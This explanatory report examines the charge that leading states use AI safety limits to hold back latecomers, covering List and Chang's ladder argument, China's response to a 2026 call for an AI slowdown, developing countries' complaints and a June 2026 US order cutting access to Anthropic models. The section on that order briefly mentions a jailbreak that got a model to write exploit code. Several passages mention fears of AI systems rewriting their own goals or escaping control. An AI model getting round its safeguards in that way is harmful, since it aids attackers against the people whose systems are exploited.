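# The charge that AI safety limits kick away the ladder for latecomer states

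## What the charge says and the terms it needs

Critics accuse the states that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) of using safety rules to keep other states behind. They say the leaders built their most capable systems under almost no limits and now want limits that would stop anyone else from doing the same. In a September 2026 essay, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the essay appeared one day after Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development worldwide and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Critics bring the same charge against companies, as in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Rushed Up the Ladder It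 Is Now Kicking Away*, but this report is about the dispute between states.

### List, Chang and the ladder

The image of the ladder comes from the German economist Friedrich List's *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), published when German manufacturing was in its early stages and England supplied most of the manufactured goods that Germans bought. List described the rules that he believed had made England great: import raw materials and export manufactured goods, keep the colonies' markets for English producers, and free trade only where England stood to gain more than it lost. English statesmen once declared in Parliament that North America should not make so much as a horseshoe nail, but they later argued for free trade. List wrote that anyone who has reached the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up" so that nobody can climb after him. He argued that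 a nation whose manufactures no rival can match does the same when it preaches free trade to others.

List's main evidence was a 1786 speech by the British prime minister, William Pitt, in favour of a trade treaty with France. Pitt argued that France was naturally suited to farming and wine and England to manufacturing, so both would grow richer by trading. List thought the speech was calculated to mislead French statesmen who were too inexperienced to see through it.

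In his preface, List confined his advice to nations that lag behind but have "the mental and material means" to catch up. He advised them to build up their own industry before competing freely with stronger nations. China in 2026 easily meets List's condition. Many countries without an AI industry may not, so their complaint needs an argument other than List's to support it.

In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) extended List's remark about Britain to rich countries in general. He argued that they press developing countries to open their markets and adopt strong patent laws, although they themselves grew rich with tariffs and subsidies, and often without any patent laws. His most striking example is the United States, which he describes as the most heavily protected economy in the world between the Civil War and the Second World War. President Ulysses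 Grant told British free-traders that America would adopt free trade "within 200 years", once it had got everything it could out of protection. After 1945, as the world's leading economy, the United States began to press free trade on poorer countries.

Besides tariffs, the ladder included the freedom to copy foreign inventions. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and the Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869 and had none until 1912, so firms in both countries could copy freely. Economists dispute whether such policies made these countries rich, and the same dispute applies to the AI version of the charge.

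### The argument step by step

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. The leading states reached their position by building ever larger AI systems, with few rules about what they might build.
2. They now forbid that route to others, or make it impracticable, and give safety as the reason.
3. Latecomers lose by this, because wealth, security and influence will depend on having such systems.
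4. The leaders gain, because their lead lasts longer than it otherwise would.

A defender of limits can deny any of these. The claim that leaders forbid the route to others is only partly true in 2026. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it shows little wish to slow AI in general. WYSO reported that President Donald Trump dismissed calls for his administration to step in as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Critics are therefore objecting both to controls already in force and to a larger body of proposals. The most prominent of those proposals in 2026 came from the heads of AI companies.

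The claim that latecomers lose depends on whether a country must build the most capable systems to prosper or only needs to use them. Whether leaders gain depends on the kind of limit, since a rule that also slows them may shrink their lead.

### Intent, effect and fairness

People who make the charge often treat three claims as one. They say that the leaders mean to hold others back, that the limits do hold others back, and that this is unfair even if the danger is real. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the others are false.

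List made a claim about intent, since he thought that Pitt knew what he was doing. In the case of AI, part of the intent is on the record. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes Amodei's prediction that his proposed measures, done well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. The reason behind that aim is still disputed. The AI governance researcher Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes another passage of the same essay, in which Amodei wants the lead of democracies to be as large as possible so that they have "breathing room" to slow down. On that reasoning the lead serves safety. A critic can answer that the reasoning is convenient for the leader, and Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.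 Amodei's essay is good evidence of what an influential American wants, but he runs a company, so it is much weaker evidence of why the American government restricts chips.

Chang's claim is mainly about effect. He concluded in a companion paper, *The real lesson for developing countries*, that rich countries are kicking away the ladder "whether intentionally or not". If that is right, proof of good faith does not answer him. The effects of AI limits have to be measured, and two need separate treatment. A limit may delay a latecomer's developers in matching today's best systems, and it may leave the latecomer's people poorer or less secure. The first can happen without the second, so a critic who has shown only delay has not yet shown that anyone is worse off.

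The charge also concerns fairness. The economist Douglas Irwin, reviewing *Kicking Away the Ladder* for the Economic History Association, summed up Chang's view as a charge of hypocrisy, because rich countries deny others the tools they used themselves. A hypocrite's advice may still be sound. If training a system of a certain power is dangerous, it does not become safe because the United States did it first. But the history does bear on who should carry the burden of restraint. A state that took its risks early, collected the gains and then asks others to forgo theirs owes them a justification, especially if the new rule exempts existing systems, which lets their holders keep what others are forbidden to build.

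Defenders of limits often show that the researchers who worry about AI are sincere, as many plainly are, and suppose that this answers the whole charge. It answers only the claim about intent, not the complaint about fairness. Critics make the opposite mistake when they quote an American who wants to hold China back and take the quote as proof that the limits do so.

### Where the analogy with tariffs is loose

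A German duty on yarn raised prices for German weavers and took some sales from English spinners. It chiefly affected the countries that traded with each other, and no one feared that it would end in disaster for the rest of the world. People who favour limits on AI fear that a powerful system would cause such a disaster if its makers could not control it or if someone turned it into a weapon.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models agreements to restrain AI, puts this difference into mathematical form with two generic countries, a leader and a follower. The follower's AI carries no risk of catastrophe until it passes a set level of capability. Above that level, its risk follows the same formula as the leader's, and each country's own safety knowledge reduces its own risk. The follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's full-speed rate. A follower that catches up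 without slowing down therefore becomes a separate source of global catastrophic risk, which gives everyone a reason to care about its progress that English spinners did not have when German yarn makers were catching up.

The half rate is an assumption, since the paper describes the safety differences between its two countries as part of the scenario. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask why the follower should be the careless one. The rest of the structure does not favour the leader. If danger begins at a certain level of capability, the leader reaches it first, so the argument from shared danger supports limiting the leader at least as early as anyone else.

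Pitt told the French that his policy would be good for both sides, and List taught his readers to distrust such appeals to the common interest. A latecomer may hear the same kind of appeal in the claim that AI limits make everyone safer. That distrust is understandable, but it is not evidence about whether a given AI system is dangerous. Experts from a latecomer state can examine that evidence for themselves if the leaders let them see it.

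### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. A leading state is one whose firms or agencies build frontier AI. A latecomer is any state behind the frontier. The term covers both near followers such as China, whose companies build strong systems some months after American companies do, and countries with no frontier developer.

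Developers make such systems by training a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until it performs well on large amounts of data. Compute is the processing power this takes. It comes from specialised chips, and engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, in a fairly regular pattern known as the scaling laws. Caputo (2025) explains that this attracted regulators because they can track the resources that go into a large training run, predict roughly how capable the result will be, and focus on the few large companies able to pay for such a run. Caputo also doubts that the approach will last, since developers seem to be moving away from the kind of training the predictions rely on. A rule that uses compute as a stand-in for capability could then miss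 dangerous systems or catch harmless ones.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Users of a closed model can only send it requests through its owner's service. Most of China's leading companies release their best models openly, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on AI risk. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot take it back. This worries people who fear misuse, but it appeals to countries that do not want to depend on a foreign company.

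Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower gain some of what the leader's training produced at a fraction of the cost. American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale and in bad faith, while China's Commerce Ministry calls it a common industry practice. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides learning from the leader's outputs, a company a few months behind can adopt methods the leader has already proved, buy similar training material for less, or hear what works.

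A safety limit is any rule that restricts how AI is built, spread or used for safety reasons. Most of the dispute is about three kinds of limit.

A ceiling limits how capable a system may be or how large a training run may be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the route from human-level AI to systems far beyond it, lists capability caps and temporary moratoria among the tools that policy debates treat as legitimate when there is not enough evidence of safety. The closest parallel in List's history is the case of the horse-shoe nail, an outright ban on making something.

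A speed limit restricts how fast capability may rise, and its advocates call this pacing. A government might restrict how much compute its companies put into new models, or how far they let AI systems do AI research. ChinaTalk points out that delaying a finished model's public release by a few months is a different measure, because the company can keep building in the meantime. Britain's preaching of free trade is not comparable to a speed limit that leaders impose on themselves, because Britain, as the strongest manufacturer, gave up very little by trading freely.

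An input control restricts what latecomers need to build AI: chips, model weights or the outputs of stronger models. A latecomer could impose a tariff without anyone's permission, but firms in the leading states own much of what it needs for AI. Chang's history therefore offers a better comparison than tariffs. Prospect's *Free trade fallacy* quotes him on countries that, once they had joined the most developed nations, "prevented the outflow of skilled workers and technologies". Of the three kinds, input controls are the one in force, and they don't restrict what the leaders themselves build.

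### How large the lead is in late 2026

The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers estimate it from how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best today.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of the comparison reported a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. These figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, though many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

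The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, which matter most to security agencies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026) puts it at six to seven months. The top open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), a joint American and British assessment also placed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, well below the newest American models in cyber work.

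By one popular measure, the two countries are almost level. Heffernan cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for a gap of about 2.7 per cent in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. The percentage means little, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena's points follow the usual formula for such ratings, a difference of 39 means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That lead is small, and it does not show which model can do the hardest work. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record. On Arena, at least, the gap had been smaller in February 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1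 trailed by only 5 points.

80,000 Hours puts China six and a half months behind the United States, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. Heffernan reports the same lag from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that the compute gap alone would put China about 13 months behind and that distillation makes up roughly half of that. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought the lag might grow to nine months as chip controls and measures against distillation took hold.

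Public tests may understate how far China lags. *How far behind are open models* compared them with private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's four-month estimate by that much would bring it close to the longer estimates, though the same correction may not apply to an index built from other tests. Six months is a reasonable working estimate of China's lag in late 2026, give or take a few months.

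Even a precise figure for the lag would not be enough for an argument about limits. In their December post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that today's lag exists while the Americans are moving at full speed and China is learning from them. They separate what Chinese developers could do with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. A slowdown or tighter controls would change the second part, and therefore the lag. None of these measurements include countries with no frontier developer. Such countries can have only what the followers choose to release, which in 2026 means models that are free to download and some months behind the best.

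## China's case that safety limits are containment

Chinese officials objected to American limits on AI almost three years before the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown. On 18 October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking equipment the day before. *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023), a report in the state-backed tabloid Global Times, presented the Initiative as the opposite of an American "blockade". China must have drafted the text before that week's restrictions, but the first American controls on AI chips had already been in place for a year.

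The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the passage on supply chains closely fits the American chip controls.

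China also used the Initiative to ask for safety measures, well before anyone asked it to slow down. It wanted developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and a testing system based on levels of risk. It supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, with a larger voice for developing countries. In *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the foreign minister gave development and security equal weight and said that one should check the brakes before setting off.

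Ma Jihua, an industry analyst whom Global Times interviewed in 2023, also objected to how the rules are made. He said that countries that lag in AI should help set the rules instead of "being forced to abide by rules set by others". On this view, countries can object even to a sensible rule if it binds them and they had no part in writing it. The Foreign Ministry was still making a similar point in June 2026, when its spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

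### The response to the September 2026 call to slow down

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed it. By Monday the Chinese government and press had responded. Their responses differ in authority and in what they claim, though Western reports often treated them as a single response from "Beijing".

The Foreign Ministry's statement was the mildest. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI and serve nobody's interest, and he called for open and inclusive development. In the remarks that the Chinese press quoted, he did not accuse anyone of using safety as a cover. Some later summaries attribute stronger claims to the ministry. For example, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) says that the ministry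 dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy. The claim about preserving American supremacy is much closer to what the newspapers wrote.

The Commerce Ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Global Times as cited in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan objects that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as White House policy. The objection is fair, since President Trump rejected the call to slow down that same weekend.

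China Daily, the state-owned English-language paper, made the full accusation, calling the three executives' agreement a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the editorial at length. The editorial said the agreement was meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen on American AI. It argued that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" and compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

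Global Times went further in an editorial, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The paper wrote that Amodei wanted to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut it out of global governance. It also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. This safety argument against containment only works if the risk is real, so the paper cannot also treat the risk as an American invention.

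The individual experts gave better arguments than the editorials, although Global Times chose whom to quote. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the leaders want to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said this could happen through the cost of testing, outside audits and compliance, which established companies can afford but later entrants may not. This is plausible, but it applies more to a start-up in a small country than to Alibaba, and it would hurt American start-ups too.

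In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang, also of Fudan, accepts that AI carries long-term risks and complains that American policy is neglecting them because of rivalry with China. He gives the most careful statement of the principle that governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries' development. Someone could agree with all of this and still want strict limits on frontier AI.

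### From chip curbs to a slowdown

The Chinese argument starts from the order of events. Washington restricted chips first. When Chinese companies built competitive models anyway, American companies and officials turned their attention to distillation. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a China Daily editorial describes a shift from hardware curbs to software curbs after the hardware curbs failed. Then Amodei, the head of one of those American companies, wrote an essay asking the industry to slow down. In it he also asked Washington to keep its chip controls and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, whom Stan quotes, saw a contradiction between Amodei's admission that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation and his call for measures to slow China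 down.

Critics can also point to Amodei's statement, which Chen takes from a Reuters report, that democracies should slow down only as far as they can while keeping their lead over China. So if safety and the lead conflict, the lead comes first. This is the best evidence in the Chinese case because Amodei stated the priority himself, and critics don't have to guess at his motives. If he is right that the lead provides "breathing room", ranking it first does not show that his concern for safety is a pretext. But China would still be in the weaker position under any arrangement he proposes.

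The weak point of the inference is that it conflates the government that restricts chips with the company heads who asked for a slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts believe both American camps, for and against a slowdown, aim to contain China. This view has some support, since Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all said that the United States must stay ahead. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one are both containment, no American position on a slowdown could count as evidence against the charge. And an official who refuses to slow down because China might catch up is openly trying to win, not using safety as a pretext.

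Xin also describes Americans as worried that China would close the gap faster if the United States slowed down or tightened its rules. A slowdown that applied only to American companies would therefore be an odd way to contain China. The charge makes more sense when applied to a combined policy in which the United States slows down while China loses chips and access to stronger models. Chinese commentators mostly criticize this combination, though their headlines tend to focus on the slowdown.

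Ma Jihua answered that the slowdown would never happen. He told Qi that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times supported this view by pointing to Anthropic's conduct. The company had signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars each for computing power, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that it hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. The Wall Street Journal, which Global Times cites, noted at the time that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

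By the end of November the companies were claiming otherwise. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and clean up its training data. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed down "at a real competitive cost". These are the companies' own accounts, and six weeks is short compared with China's lag of about six months. If true, they still contradict Ma's prediction, but they don't address the complaint about chips.

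### The advisers in Hong Kong

On 2 December 2026, senior Chinese scientists and policy advisers discussed the slowdown at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported their remarks the next day, and other outlets relied on its report. The remarks deserve more weight than quotes in Global Times because the speakers work on AI or its governance and addressed an international audience.

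Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao did allow restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

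Gao's argument differs from the containment charge. Someone who objects to American limits because they are unfair should be willing to consider a fair one, but Gao's reason would count against a general slowdown even if the United States accepted the same terms. The containment charge therefore does not explain all of the Chinese opposition, some of which might remain even if the limits were fair.

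Gao's exception is wider than it looks, because it covers systems that escape their design limits or change their own goals, which are exactly what many American safety researchers fear. Such systems are difficult to recognise in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. If he is right, a regulator who follows Gao must either wait until a system has misbehaved or restrict a broader class of systems beforehand, which Gao wants to avoid.

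Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He proposed civil aviation as a model, with strict safety rules, continued innovation and mandatory reporting of incidents. That model would slow development more than he suggests, because aviation regulators do not let a new type of airliner carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe. The same rule for frontier AI would restrict new models at least as much as Amodei's November proposal of a 60-to-90-day wait before companies deploy new capabilities.

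Nobody on the panel seems to have disputed the underlying danger. Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish account of the forum, reports Xue as saying that this process has already begun in the industry. Unlike Amodei, he favored continuous attention to how models behave rather than a slowdown.

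### What China's own safety rules show

On 14 September, the same day as the China Daily editorial, China released an updated AI safety governance framework. An official standards body wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times, the framework says that AI is showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance because its speed and direction could exceed "human anticipation and control". Two days earlier, Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as a reason for caution.

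The drafters cannot have written a national framework in two days in reply to an essay, and the concern predates the essay. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the previous version, which China released in September 2025. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an article in a state science newspaper, describes the original 2024 framework as closely tied to the Global AI Governance Initiative. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). The worry is older among scientists, and Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group in the late 2010s. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled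 by MIRI, an American institute that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, includes a Chinese warning that AI could cause human extinction.

This is good evidence that the danger is not merely an American pretext, since a Chinese regulator has no reason to promote Anthropic's warnings. But it is weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Chinese experts read American research, so their agreement may not be independent, and a call for vigilance contains no estimate of how likely the harm is. The Chinese government may also have diplomatic reasons to speak about these risks, since a country that ignored them would have a weak claim to help write the rules.

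China also regulates its own companies. Fudan University's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* describes the Interim Measures on generative AI, which have been in force since 15 August 2023 and set red lines for algorithmic manipulation, synthetic media and unsafe training practices. Other rules cover recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one.

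These rules are evidence against the claim by some Americans that China would never restrain its AI industry, but they are weaker evidence that China is sincere about catastrophic risk. They mainly govern what companies offer to the public and how they treat users, and they don't limit how capable frontier AI can become or how fast it is developed. A government that wanted to control information would have reason to write many of them even if it dismissed the risk of runaway AI. The safety framework does address runaway AI, but its legal force is doubtful. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law firm's note on the first version, describes it as non-binding guidance.

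*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) gives another reason for caution. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that governments give up safety rules because they fear that a rival will pull ahead. He sees this pattern in both the United States and China. He thinks it makes little sense, because AI spreads too quickly for the resulting lead to last. Gao did not mention fear of a rival in his reported remarks, but a regulator who put development first whenever it conflicted with safety would end up with the weak rules that Abiri describes.

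### Accepting the risk without accepting the terms

China can fairly reply that admitting a danger does not oblige it to accept another state's remedy. Two countries may agree that AI could escape human control but disagree about who should slow down, who should inspect whom, and whether either may cut off the other's chips. The framework leaves those questions open. China's reply predates September 2026, since the Initiative of 2023 both supported human control of AI and opposed technological barriers.

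The reply would be stronger if China said which terms it would accept. There are some hints. The Initiative calls for "equal rules" for all countries, made by consensus. China Daily wrote that the two powers should "cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed their planned talks on AI safety. Gong wanted both sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report. These statements are compatible with limits on frontier AI, since countries could have an equal right to develop AI and still be barred from building some systems. But none of them commits China to limiting how capable its own systems become, even if the United States accepted an identical limit. Until Beijing takes a position on that, outsiders cannot tell whether it objects to unfair limits or to limits in general.

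### What China gains from the charge

China makes the charge as a near follower, and its own commentators disagree about whether it is still behind. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) quotes a manager at Alibaba's cloud business who put China only "100 days behind" in frontier AI, though he has a commercial reason to make the gap look small. *Beyond the AI race* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026), an opinion piece for China Daily, describes a growing perception that China is no longer just catching up and has become a leading AI power. A country in that position gains more than most from rules that slow the leader and leave followers free, and it has less claim to speak for countries that have no frontier developer.

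China is also a large supplier of AI. According to Global Times, a spring 2026 report found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers had built more than 113,000 further models on Alibaba's Qwen series. China Daily's *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026) boasts that Chinese models are becoming part of the applications that Silicon Valley builds. Beijing also promotes Chinese AI abroad. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the July 2026 conference in Shanghai as a crucial venue for pitching an alternative model of AI development. Strict rules on open-weight models would damage that business and the influence it brings.

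Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whom Stan quotes, made a similar point about the other side when she noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That competition is a reason to check Amodei's claims, but it does not make them wrong. Beijing's commercial interest likewise does not make American chip controls fair, but it is a reason to notice when Beijing is silent about a risk. China's case abroad relies heavily on free, downloadable models as the answer to American monopoly. Its 2025 safety framework had listed the abuse of such models as a growing concern, but the state newspapers that attacked Amodei in September did not mention this.

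## The case made by countries that do not build frontier AI

China objects to limits that could stop it from catching up with the United States, but most countries have no prospect of catching up. They buy AI from American companies or download it from Chinese ones, and will probably do so for years. Their governments fear that this dependence will become permanent, leaving foreigners to decide which systems their citizens may use and on what terms.

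Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, described this fear at a UN Security Council session on AI in September 2026, where Altman and Amodei also spoke. She said developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or simply receive standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Unlike the nations List wrote for, Congo could not build frontier AI even if every limit on it were lifted, so Wagner's complaint has to be about the terms on which Congo depends on other countries' AI. Countries like Congo complain that rich states set the agenda, that their access can end suddenly, and that they cannot test the systems the limits cover.

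### Misuse and missed use

LaForge (2024), an analyst at the American think tank New America, states the complaint about the agenda most clearly in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*. He argues that countries with advanced AI industries worry mostly about misuse, in which he includes loss of human control, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", the risk of going without the benefits of AI in farming, health and education. He argued that Britain's AI safety summit, calls for a pause and proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency all concentrated on containing AI, and he thought this would "cement the power of large rich-world incumbents" and hold back young AI companies in poorer countries.

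LaForge's main evidence is a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, which New America prepared with Brazil's Igarapé Institute. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7 per cent from Latin America and Africa. The review is good evidence of who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules do harm. LaForge's example of harm is a licensing system that might suit Brussels but stifle start-ups in Nairobi. Whether it would stifle them depends on how many developers need a licence. A rule for only the largest training runs would not affect a Kenyan start-up that adapts someone else's model.

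The agenda had also begun to change before he wrote. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes this change across three summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was about the risks of frontier AI. The Seoul summit of May 2024 gave more attention to inclusion and global inequality, and the Paris summit of February 2025 aimed at practical steps, including access to safe AI.

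At the Paris summit, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called both for common standards that address the risks of AI and for its benefits to reach regions short of computing power, talent, data or money. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the same summit that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This is close to the ladder argument, but it came from the leading state, and Vance used it against regulation in general.

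By September 2026 LaForge's division no longer matched countries' positions well. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN General Assembly's annual debate, said that 128 delegations had spoken about AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. The Straits Times describes leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America asking for coordinated global rules. Trump, meanwhile, told the assembly that the danger was vastly overblown. In November Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, asked the Security Council for inclusive development of new technologies and restraint in their military use. *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (News, 2026) quotes his demand that AI systems never target nuclear command and control. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so it has a direct interest in such a rule.

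Developing countries worry about losing the benefits of AI as well as about its misuse. They can still object that rich countries give those lost benefits too little weight when deciding how strict a limit should be. The right weight depends partly on the size of the benefits, which nobody knows. According to The Straits Times, the World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade. The International Monetary Fund had said in July that AI could add about 4 per cent to the economy of Sub-Saharan Africa over ten years, less than half a percentage point a year. The World Bank's figure depends on countries acting quickly on electricity, internet connections and skills. Where those are missing, people would miss most of the benefits whatever the leading states did about frontier AI.

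### The cut-off of June 2026

The complaint about access is based on Anthropic's release of two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

On Friday, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce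 Department had sent it. An Associated Press report, carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), calls it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable to find software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from the same Chinese series as Kimi K3. If that is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere.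 But Anthropic wanted to sell its model again, and most of the public account of the evidence comes from the company.

The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The common summary, that Washington cut off foreign users, describes the order correctly but omits that Americans lost access too.

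Some American organisations regained access first, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to them on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The interruption lasted a little under three weeks, somewhat longer than Bove's headline suggests. Foreign organisations with access to Mythos may have waited longer, because on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing wider access for domestic and international partners with the government.

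Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions when he withdrew the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes his letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of these and future models. Reuters links Washington's closer oversight of new models to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse them. OpenAI had also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

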